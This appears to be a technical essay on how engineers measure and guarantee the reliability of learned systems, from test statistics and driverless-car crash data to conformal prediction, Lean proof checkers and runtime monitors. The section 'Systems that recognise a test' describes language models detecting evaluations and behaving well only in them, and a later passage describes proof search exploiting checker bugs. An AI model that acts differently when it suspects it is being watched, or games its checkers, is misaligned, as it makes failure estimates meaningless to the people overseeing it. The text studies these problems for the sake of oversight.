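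Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a network's failure probability as

p = Σ Op(x) · fail(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs x. Op(x) is the probability of meeting x in use (the operational profile), and fail(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it doesn't. The safety standard IEC 61508 uses an equivalent measure for conventional systems. Because of Op(x), a program has a failure probability only in a particular use. Rushby gave the example of a text editor with a 97% chance of getting through eight hours without a failure when a secretary uses it, but only 83% when a hacker does.

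### What a run of passes shows

Suppose testers draw n cases independently from the operational profile and the program passes them all. If its failure probability is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure probability. A program with a higher failure probability would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such test runs. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

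| Passes without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

To support a target of 1 failure in 1,000, the program has to pass about 3,000 tests in a row. If it fails once, it needs about 4,740 tests in total. If the engineers repair the fault, they have a new program, so strictly they should restart the count.

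If the hospital's rules passed 3,000 old cases, the upper limit on their failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, a hospital that gives 200,000 doses a year could still give 200 bad ones. The limit holds only if the cases were independent, so 3,000 prescriptions for the same hundred long-stay patients would be much weaker evidence.

The network learned from the hospital's past prescriptions, so it may do better on those cases than on new ones. The engineers therefore have to test it on cases they kept out of the training data. The rules have a milder form of this problem if pharmacists wrote some of them in response to the test cases.

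### The tests of MYCIN and R1

Rushby noted that MYCIN's formal evaluation used 10 test cases and that R1, a program that configured VAX computers, was tested on 50. Even if the programs had passed every case, the upper limits on their failure rates would have been about 26% and 6%. He thought such small tests were meant to show that a system could work well, not to measure how often it worked badly.

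*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's prescriptions for ten patients with meningitis with those of seven Stanford doctors and a medical student, and with the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists rated all the prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a program. Of their 80 ratings of MYCIN, 52 (65%) were favourable. The best human score was 62.5%, and the five Stanford faculty members averaged 55.5%.

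MYCIN's lead over the best doctor was therefore two ratings out of eighty, and the eighty ratings covered only ten patients, so they were not independent tests. A majority of the specialists accepted MYCIN's prescription in seven of the ten cases. If the other three count as failures, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability is 61%. In all ten cases, MYCIN's drugs would have worked against the organism that doctors eventually identified. By this narrower standard, the upper limit is 26%.

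Neither limit strictly applies to ordinary patients, because a physician deliberately chose difficult and varied cases. Yu and colleagues also mention less formal testing on several hundred other cases. Their evaluation is good evidence that hand-written rules could match specialists on hard cases, but it provides little information about how often they would fail in a hospital.

R1's developers planned to test it on 50 orders at a time and correct any faults between rounds. Instead, they ran five rounds, each on the ten most recent orders. If they made corrections after each round, the final version had been tested on at most ten orders. A year later, a human expert was still changing 40% to 50% of R1's configurations.

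Small samples alone don't explain this very well. If R1 had been failing on 40% of orders, it would have had only a 0.6% chance of passing ten in a row. The expert may have been applying a different standard from the original evaluators, who had disagreed among themselves about the right way to configure a computer. Rushby also criticised the choice of recent orders, many of which were trivial. Hard cases are better for finding faults, but recent orders give a better estimate of the failure rate if there are enough of them and they resemble future orders.

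### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators may require that a critical aircraft system fail less than once in a billion hours. By the same formula, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to show this, or about 340,000 years. The requirement is defensible because even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

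Butler and Finelli considered a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. At that rate, the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. They examined several ways of shortening the wait.

One approach was to extrapolate from the process of finding and fixing faults. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft requirement. But the last faults would appear so rarely that, for each of six such programs, finding the final fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

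Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and the remaining ones are harder to find and less worth fixing. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are difficult for everyone, and networks can also share mistakes because they were trained on the same data. To show that joint failures are rare enough,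 testers would have to run the combined system for as long as before.

Testing faster than real time works better, but only for systems that people use infrequently. A flight-control computer processes ten or more inputs per second. If it processed one per day and each test took a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years would fall to about sixteen months. They excluded infrequently used systems because they were studying real-time control, but the hospital's program is closer to that kind. At a thousandth of a second per dose, it could run three million tests in fifty minutes.

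The hospital would then need three million realistic patient cases and a way to judge the answers. A computer can check each dose against the ceiling. But if a pharmacist has to review the doses at one minute each, the reviews would take about twenty-five working years. Rushby reported that the experts in an early evaluation of MYCIN took a year to return all their booklets.

He suggested using a simple weighted sum of the inputs as a screen. When the program and the sum agree, the testers check only a sample of the answers and accept the rest. An expert decides the cases where the program and the sum disagree. Such sums can predict surprisingly well. In one study, experts' predictions of students' grades correlated 0.37 with the real grades, while an equally weighted sum of the factors reached 0.60. The program and the sum could make the same mistake, so the hospital would need enough random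 checks to detect this.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument and agreed that cheap computing had made much longer test runs feasible. They added that longer runs make doubts about the simulator, and about the program that judges the answers, more important. After three million simulated passes, the hospital should probably worry most about whether its simulated patients are realistic.

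### Evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it, and a Bayesian calculation can include this. It starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates that belief with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini first worked out the case of an observer with no useful prior knowledge. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

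t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand failure-free hours therefore give even odds of another thousand, but only about a 0.1% chance of another million.

In the simplest version of their formula, prior knowledge has the same effect as b extra hours of failure-free running. After t₀ hours of testing without failure, the probability of another t hours without failure is (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t). For even odds of a million more failure-free hours after a thousand-hour test, an observer needs b = 999,000, so almost all of the confidence must come from what the observer knew before the test.

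Confidence that a system meets an extreme reliability requirement could come from its developer's record. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is 1 in 12. A project counts as a success only if its product met the extreme requirement, and owners seldom know whether theirs did. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

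A proof is a stronger source of confidence than testing. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini emphasised that proofs and careful development are evidence that a program has no faults, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate. Such evidence is useful over long periods. If engineers are 99% sure that a program can never fail in a certain way, the chance that it ever will is at most 1%, however long it runs. By comparison, a program that fails on average once in a million hours is almost certain to fail within a hundred million hours.

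Learned systems are at a disadvantage here. Bensalem and colleagues argue that failures of machine-learning models are so easy to find that no one can expect a perfect model of a real-world task. Nobody will be 99% sure, for example, that a pedestrian detector never misses a pedestrian. But an argument that relies on such confidence still works for narrow properties that engineers can prove, such as the dose ceiling, and it never worked for expert systems whose builders expected them to be wrong sometimes.

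The lowest failure probability that developers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence they can feasibly gather. Littlewood and Strigini therefore gave no universal figure, and they complained that people cited them as saying that no one could demonstrate a failure probability below one in 10,000 or 100,000. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

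### What driverless mileage can settle

Driverless taxis have produced one of the largest public records of a system with learned components in use. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The approximate counts below follow from its published percentages and differences:

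| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

The differences for injuries and airbags are far too large to be luck. Three serious crashes is a small count, but it is enough to show that the true average for this distance is far below 58. If the average were even nine, Waymo would have had three or fewer only about 2% of the time.

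Results from single cities are harder to judge. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries, which it lists as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes on average over the same 8.6 million miles, and a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. If human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average 2.7 over Waymo's total distance. An equally safe fleet would have none about 7% of the time, so even a record with no fatal crashes would fall just short of the usual 95% standard.

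The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research organisation, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, which is close to Waymo's figure. The reduction was 68% for all crashes that a person would normally report to the police. It ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the sample was small and Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one.

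The police-report figure depends on IIHS's judgement about which incidents a reasonable person would have reported, because until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report much smaller incidents than ordinary drivers do. IIHS kept only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged. It couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

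These results apply to the places and conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, in cities with little snow. It also combines many versions of the software, so a new version could be worse without changing the total much. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles up to the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the following three months. Human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over that distance, so even if one version had driven all of it, the data could reveal a large change in the rate of serious crashes but not a small one.

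The comparison is possible only because human drivers crash fairly often. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 271 million miles is about 13.6 million hours. If there were no failures in that time, the upper limit on the failure rate would be one in 4.5 million hours. Testing against an aircraft requirement of one failure in a billion hours would take more than two hundred times as much driving.

### Conformal prediction

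Instead of estimating how often a single answer is wrong, engineers can have the system give a range of answers that is wrong no more often than a chosen rate. *Conformal prediction* does this for any program that makes predictions. Suppose the hospital wants a range that contains the dose a pharmacist would choose for at least 90% of patients:

1. The engineers set aside n cases that they did not use for training, for example 99.
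2. For each case, they calculate the error, the distance between the network's dose and the pharmacist's.
3. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th. Suppose it is 6 mg.
4. For each new patient, the system reports the network's dose plus or minus 6 mg.

The proof is short. Include the new patient's error with the 99 old ones. If all hundred cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore 90%, and in that case the range contains the pharmacist's dose. (Ties between errors can only help.)

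The guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly, because larger errors produce wider ranges. The method works just as well on the three hundred rules. But a stricter guarantee requires more cases, and for 99.9% the engineers would have to set aside at least 999.

The 90% is also an average over patients. If a tenth of the patients are children, the ranges could be right for 95% of adults and 45% of children and still meet the guarantee. The engineers can set aside cases for children and repeat the steps for them, but they have to think of that group in advance. The range also covers the dose a pharmacist would choose, which may not be the right dose.

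### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* is a statistical way to show local robustness, the property that small changes to an image leave its label the same. It treats the network as a black box, so it can be used on networks that are too large for a verifier:

1. Make a few copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on these copies and note the most common label.
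3. Make a fresh, larger set of noisy copies and count how many get that label.
4. From the count, calculate a 95% lower limit, q, on the probability that a noisy copy gets the label.
5. If q is more than ½, the most likely label stays the same for every image within a distance of R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q).

Φ⁻¹(q) is how many standard deviations above the average a point must be for a fraction q of the bell curve to lie below it. The distance is the straight-line distance, calculated from the changes to all the pixels together.

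Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label. The formula for a run of passes gives a failure limit of 0.3%, so q is 99.7%, Φ⁻¹(q) is about 2.75, and R is about 0.69. An attacker could change one pixel by 0.69, or 10,000 pixels by 0.0069 each, without changing the most likely label. Ten thousand copies with the same label would increase R only to about 0.86.

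The guarantee holds because nearby images have overlapping clouds of noisy copies. Changing an image by a distance d moves its whole cloud by d. In the worst case, this lowers the label's probability from q to Φ(z − d/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x and z = Φ⁻¹(q). Even then, the probability stays above ½ until d reaches σz, which is R.

Unlike conformal prediction, which depends on new patients resembling old ones, randomized smoothing makes no assumption about where the image came from. Its randomness comes from noise that the engineers add, so they can make sure the noise has the right distribution. However, the guarantee covers only the vote over noisy copies, so the hospital or carmaker has to install that vote in place of the original network. Each certificate also has up to a 5% chance of being false unless the engineers choose a stricter level. As with a verifier's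 proof of robustness, the label itself may be wrong.

### When the inputs change

Failure estimates and conformal ranges both assume that the test cases resemble the cases in use. There is an exact limit on how much a difference can matter. Let P be the distribution of test inputs and Q the distribution in use. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs:

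TV(P, Q) = max over sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Let P be the distribution of inputs in testing and Q the distribution of inputs in use. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. The inputs on which the program fails are one such set, so the failure rate can't differ between testing and use by more than TV(P, Q).

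Suppose 5% of the hospital's test cases were children, but a new clinic raises their share to 20%, and nothing else changes. The total variation distance is 0.15. If the network passed 3,000 tests, this gives a correct but not very helpful upper bound of 0.1% + 15% = 15.1% on its failure rate in use.

The engineers can bound the failure rate better if they know how the mix of patients has changed. Children are four times as common as before and no other patients have become more common, so the failure rate has at most quadrupled, to 0.4%. However, this reasoning doesn't apply to kinds of patients who were absent from the tests. If 1% of future patients have a condition that no test case had, the network could fail on all of them, and the failure rate could be ten times the limit the hospital thought it had established.

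To keep a target of 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need to know that almost no patients of an unfamiliar kind will arrive, and it can't learn that from the old cases. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, warns that the error can be arbitrarily large if the system is used mostly on cases that the training data covered poorly. He recommends dividing the intended conditions into scenarios and collecting data for each one, instead of gathering whatever is available.

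Scenarios help with testing too. If the network passes 3,000 tests on children and another 3,000 on adults, the hospital has an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate for each group, and that limit holds even if the proportion of children to adults changes. Ten groups would need 30,000 tests. The hospital could also use a detector for unusual patients, but Dietterich says that no method can guarantee that it will detect every novel case.

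Testing has the same limits for rules, which can also fail on patients their writers never imagined. A pharmacist can read the rules and predict what they will do with an unfamiliar patient, but that advantage comes from inspection, not testing. Test results are no more reliable for rules than for a network.

### Why neuron coverage disappointed

Programmers also use structural coverage to choose tests. For rule-based systems, Rushby proposed that the tests should use every rule at least once and preferably include, for each rule, one case in which it applies and one in which it doesn't. With three hundred rules, that means six hundred outcomes to cover. If the tests never trigger the rule for patients with weak kidneys, the engineers know which patients are missing from the tests.

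Researchers tried to apply this idea to neural networks with *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds some threshold in at least one test. The toy dosing network has a single unit, which computes h = max(0, 0.8w − 1.3k + 2), where weight w and kidney function k lie between 0 and 1. The expression inside the max is never less than 0.7, so with a threshold of zero, a test on any one patient gives 100% neuron coverage but shows almost nothing about the doses for other patients.

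Stricter measures can count combinations of active and inactive units, but the number of combinations doubles with each added unit. Even within one combination, the network can be right for some patients and wrong for others. The underlying problem, according to Bensalem and colleagues, is that neurons don't have clear meanings the way a program's variables do, and layers don't correspond to program statements. A coverage score may therefore be unrelated to the property the testers care about, and they can't work out from an inactive unit which kind of patient they left out of the tests.

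Dietterich suggests checking the gaps between examples instead. Engineers would take two neighbouring training cases and calculate the furthest that the network's output departs, anywhere between them, from a straight line connecting its outputs for those cases. If this distance is small, the network does nothing strange between the two cases. The method doesn't require the network's units to have meanings, but the calculation may not be feasible for large networks.

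### Systems that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that a system treats an input the same way in a test as in use. This is true of the hospital's network, because its weights are fixed and it receives only a few numbers about a patient, which don't show whether a tester or a doctor entered them.

Developers can deliberately write conventional software that breaks this assumption. In 2015, it became public that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained code that recognised laboratory emissions tests and ran the full emission controls only during those tests. Regulators could have repeated the laboratory test thousands of times without finding the problem.

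A language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone programming it to. Details in the text it reads, such as an invented company or a suspiciously tidy mailbox, can reveal that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

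A failure estimate can be badly wrong if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, recognises 90% of tests, and always behaves well in those. Testers will see failures in only 0.5% of tests, a tenth of the true rate. If it recognises every test, they will see no failures, and more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in the wrong estimate. A model that suspects a test won't necessarily behave differently, though, and it may have the same suspicion in real use.

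If a model can always distinguish tests from real use, the two sets of inputs don't overlap. Their total variation distance is then 1, so the bound on changing inputs doesn't limit the failure rate in use, which could be anything up to 100%.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by replaying real requests that users have agreed to share. This works fairly well for a model that only answers questions. An agent also takes actions, and as soon as it does something that didn't happen in the recorded case, the testers have to invent the replies of the people and programs it deals with. For example, they can't send its emails to real customers to see how the customers would reply.

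## Checking a learned component's outputs with fixed rules

The hospital can also check each dose before anyone gives it. Suppose a network g proposes a dose g(x) for patient x, and a small checking program accepts or rejects it. If the checker rejects the dose, the system uses a fallback b(x) instead. With φ as the specification, the engineers need to establish two facts:

- Whenever the checker accepts a dose y for patient x, φ(x, y) is true.
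- φ(x, b(x)) is true for every patient x.

The system then always meets the specification, because its output is either a dose that the checker accepted or the fallback. The proof doesn't depend on how g works, so the engineers can retrain the network, or rent one whose weights they can't see, without redoing it.

This arrangement is most useful when an answer is much easier to check than to find, as with Rushby's loading planner. Mathematics now has an extreme example.

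### A proof of 17 million lines

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* does this checking. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every proof has to pass the kernel, so people can use unreliable tools to find proofs as long as the kernel is correct.

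On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, on four grounds:

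- Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the exported proof.

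The checkers worked on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker, nanoda, took less than 28 minutes. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that its theorems were identical to the originals and that all six kernels he ran accepted it.

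Mathematicians therefore knew the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. Rubinstein was still writing a guide to the proof with the help of AI. The 265-page second draft reduced the hypothesis to thirteen others and proved none of them outright. The hospital could likewise rely on a checked dose limit without understanding the network.

### Does the statement say what people meant?

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement expresses the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

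Someone would discover that mistake, because no correct proof of the statement exists. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If someone excluded zero but accidentally limited n to multiples of 4, the checker would accept a proof of a case that Fermat had already proved in the seventeenth century.

Readers can also misjudge which statement a proof supports. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did. One paper claimed to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its main Lean theorem was only a corollary from the paper.

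The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to trust because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, another theorem that an AI system has proved in Lean, is harder to check. It depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. The strongest evidence that the definitions were right was that the system had proved the theorem from them. This is evidence because a wrong definition would often make the theorem false, but the proof wouldn't reveal a definition that made the theorem too easy.

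The hospital's dose-ceiling rule is short enough for a pharmacist to check in a few minutes. A specification of good dosing might be thousands of lines long, which would give the hospital the same problem the mathematicians have.

### Faults in the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof because its kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that a week-old version of nanoda also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. The disproof exploited both bugs by placing an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that Lean's kernel did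 not check.

De Moura, who created Lean, still considers independent checkers worthwhile because the false proof needed two different bugs. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was less impressed, and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. A few such failures can't settle how much protection a second checker gives, but they show that we shouldn't estimate the chance of both checkers failing by simply multiplying their separate failure probabilities.

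This matters more when the proposer is good at searching. An ordinary mistake is unlikely to get past two checkers, but a system that tries millions of proofs until one passes may find a gap in both, even if nobody intended it to. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked, but AI models had become very good at finding such bugs.

He responded by building a checker with its own proof. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote this checker, con-leche, and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the compiler that turns it into a runnable program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker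 into another programming language, Rust, and a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. An error in one compiler is unlikely to occur in the other.

The result is one learned system's work checking another's. People can rely on it without trusting Claude because Lean's official kernel accepted the proof about con-leche.

### AI-written programs that come with proofs

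Con-leche is an unusually difficult example of *verified code generation*, in which an AI system writes a program together with a proof that it meets a specification. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes the result as code, a specification and a proof. If the specification is right and the verifier accepts the proof, the engineers don't need to know how the model arrived at the code.

Several benchmarks use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In DafnyBench, the model gets a program and its specification and has to supply the hints the verifier needs to complete the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% for the strongest single model in a later one. In the later study, about 96% of the programs were solved by at least one model.

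Starting from a description in ordinary language is harder, because the model also has to write the specification. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) tested seven models with downloadable weights on eleven programming problems. Given only the description, five never produced a program that passed Dafny's verifier. Gemma 4-31B, one of the other two, solved up to 55% of the problems when allowed five attempts. Stronger models existed in 2026, and Dafny's syntax caused part of the difficulty, so the results are a poor guide to what the best models can do.

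A program can pass the verifier without solving the problem. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of patients by age, and the model writes the specification "each patient in the output is at least as old as the one before". A program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same patients as the input. *SkillForge* (2026) therefore measures separately how often programs pass the verifier and how often they also behave like a reference program.

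The hospital could use this technology to build its checker. An AI system would write the program that compares each dose with the ceiling, and a proof that the program blocks every dose above it. The engineers would read only the specification. The network that proposes doses would not change.

### When the system has to act

Rejecting a bad proof only causes a delay, but if a monitor rejects an action proposed by a car's learned controller, the car is still moving and something has to steer and brake it. A runtime monitor for physical actions therefore needs a fallback that will still work when the monitor switches to it.

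In the *Simplex architecture*, a design from the 1990s, an advanced controller normally runs the system, a simpler baseline controller stands by, and a decision program chooses between them. The decision program checks whether the advanced controller's action would leave the system in a *recoverable* state, meaning one from which the baseline controller could still keep the system safe. It does not judge whether the action is good.

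*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version called black-box Simplex, in which the decision program looks only a couple of steps ahead:

1. It predicts where the system will be if the advanced controller stays in charge for the next two steps.
2. If that state is recoverable, the advanced controller continues.
3. If it isn't, the baseline controller takes over at the next step, while recovery is still possible.

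The safety argument is an induction like the one for the grocery bags. The system starts in a recoverable state, and every step the decision program allows leaves it in one. The advanced controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, but the engineers still have to know how the baseline controller behaves and how the physical system responds to it.

Aviation engineers call this approach *runtime assurance*, and the standard ASTM F3269 sets out how to use it to limit the behaviour of complex aircraft functions. A related system on F-16 fighters monitors a human pilot. It repeatedly predicts the path of an automatic pull-up and compares it with a terrain map. If the aircraft is about to run out of room for that manoeuvre, the system takes control and pulls up. The method works for both pilots and networks because the prediction concerns only the aircraft and the recovery manoeuvre.

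Finding a fallback is easier for some systems than for others. A car can usually brake to a stop, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. In the Warsaw landing, keeping the spoilers retracted was safe in flight but dangerous once the aircraft was on the ground. Stopping a software agent can also cause harm. If an agent is moving patient records to a new database and the monitor halts it after it deletes the old copy but before it writes the new one, the records are lost. A better monitor would block the deletion until the new copy existed.

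If the hospital's network proposes a dose above the ceiling, referring the case to a pharmacist is a better fallback than lowering the dose to the ceiling, provided that a pharmacist is available and the patient can wait. Suppose a patient needs 20 mg, the ceiling is 100 mg and the network proposes 900 mg because of a faulty input. If the system lowered the dose to the ceiling, it would meet its specification, but the patient would get 100 mg, five times the right dose.

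### Shields for reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A *shield* blocks actions that could lead the agent to violate the specification. Engineers can calculate the shield in advance from a model of the environment.

Take a car that moves along a row of cells towards a wall. Its speed is the number of cells it moves per step. At each step, it can raise its speed by one, keep it, or lower it by one, and it then moves at the new speed. It crashes if it moves further than the number of free cells in front of it. The engineers compute the safe states by working backwards:

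1. They list every state, meaning every combination of speed and free cells, in which the car has not crashed.
2. They delete each state in which every available action leads to a crash or to a deleted state.
3. They repeat this until there is nothing left to delete.

A car with speed 2 and no free cells has to move at least one cell, so the first round deletes that state. A car with speed 3 and two free cells can brake to speed 2, but it then uses up both cells and ends with speed 2 and no free cells, which the first round deleted. The second round therefore deletes this state too. Bak and Tran's search for collisions worked backwards in much the same way.

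The remaining states follow a simple rule. A car that brakes as hard as possible from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 more cells, so it needs at least that many. At speed 3 with seven free cells, the shield gives these verdicts:

| Action | New speed | Free cells left | Cells needed to stop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | 5 | 1 | Allow |
| Keep speed | 3 | 4 | 3 | Allow |
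| Accelerate | 4 | 3 | 6 | Block |

The engineers deleted every state that had no allowed action, so the agent can always do something. As long as the model is right, the agent never crashes, even at the start of training, when its choices are random. But an agent that trains behind a shield may never learn to avoid the wall by itself, so removing the shield later could be dangerous.

The calculation requires much more computing power as the model grows. A model with 1,000 distances and 50 speeds has 50,000 states. Adding a second vehicle with its own distance and speed raises the number to 2.5 billion. Engineers often have to simplify the model to make the calculation feasible, and a simplification that leaves out a real danger makes the shield unsafe.

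### A monitor for braking

On a real road, the monitor has to calculate with distances and braking forces. Suppose a learned controller drives a car at speed v towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes take effect after a delay τ and then slow the car at a constant rate a. The car travels vτ during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking, so its stopping distance is

d = vτ + v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 5 m/s², needs 10 + 40 = 50 m to stop. The monitor lets the learned controller drive as long as the car could still stop in time, and otherwise applies the brakes.

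The monitor also has to allow for the time between its checks. If it runs ten times a second, the car travels 2 m before the next check, so the monitor has to brake if the obstacle is less than 52 m away, even though the stopping distance is 50 m. If the controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the monitor can allow it only if the obstacle is at least about 53 m away, because the car will be going slightly faster at the next check.

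With these rules, engineers can prove that the car never hits a stationary obstacle that it detects in time. The proof assumes that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², so it doesn't cover a wet road that allows only 3 m/s². On that road, the car needs 10 + 66.7 m, or about 77 m, to stop. If the monitor starts braking at 50 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s, or 46 km/h.

The engineers could assume weaker brakes from the beginning, but then the car has to drive more slowly. The last column below assumes that its sensors can detect obstacles up to 60 m away and ignores the extra distance between checks:

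| Assumed braking | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Highest safe speed with 60 m of vision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 50 m | 80 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | 77 m | 63 km/h |
| 1 m/s², as on ice | 210 m | 38 km/h |

A monitor that always assumed ice would keep the car safe in all three conditions, but the car would be too slow for most passengers. If the monitor adjusted its assumption to the weather, the guarantee would depend on the system that detects ice. The guarantee already depends on the system that measures the distance to the obstacle, which is partly learned in most self-driving cars.

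### False interventions

A monitor can also brake when there is no danger, and sudden braking may cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the monitor makes ten checks a second and gives a false alarm in one check in a million. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it brakes for no reason about once every 28 hours. If the learned controller creates a real danger once in 10,000 hours, there are about 360 false interventions for every necessary one. If one false intervention in 360 leads to a collision, the monitor causes as many collisions as it prevents.

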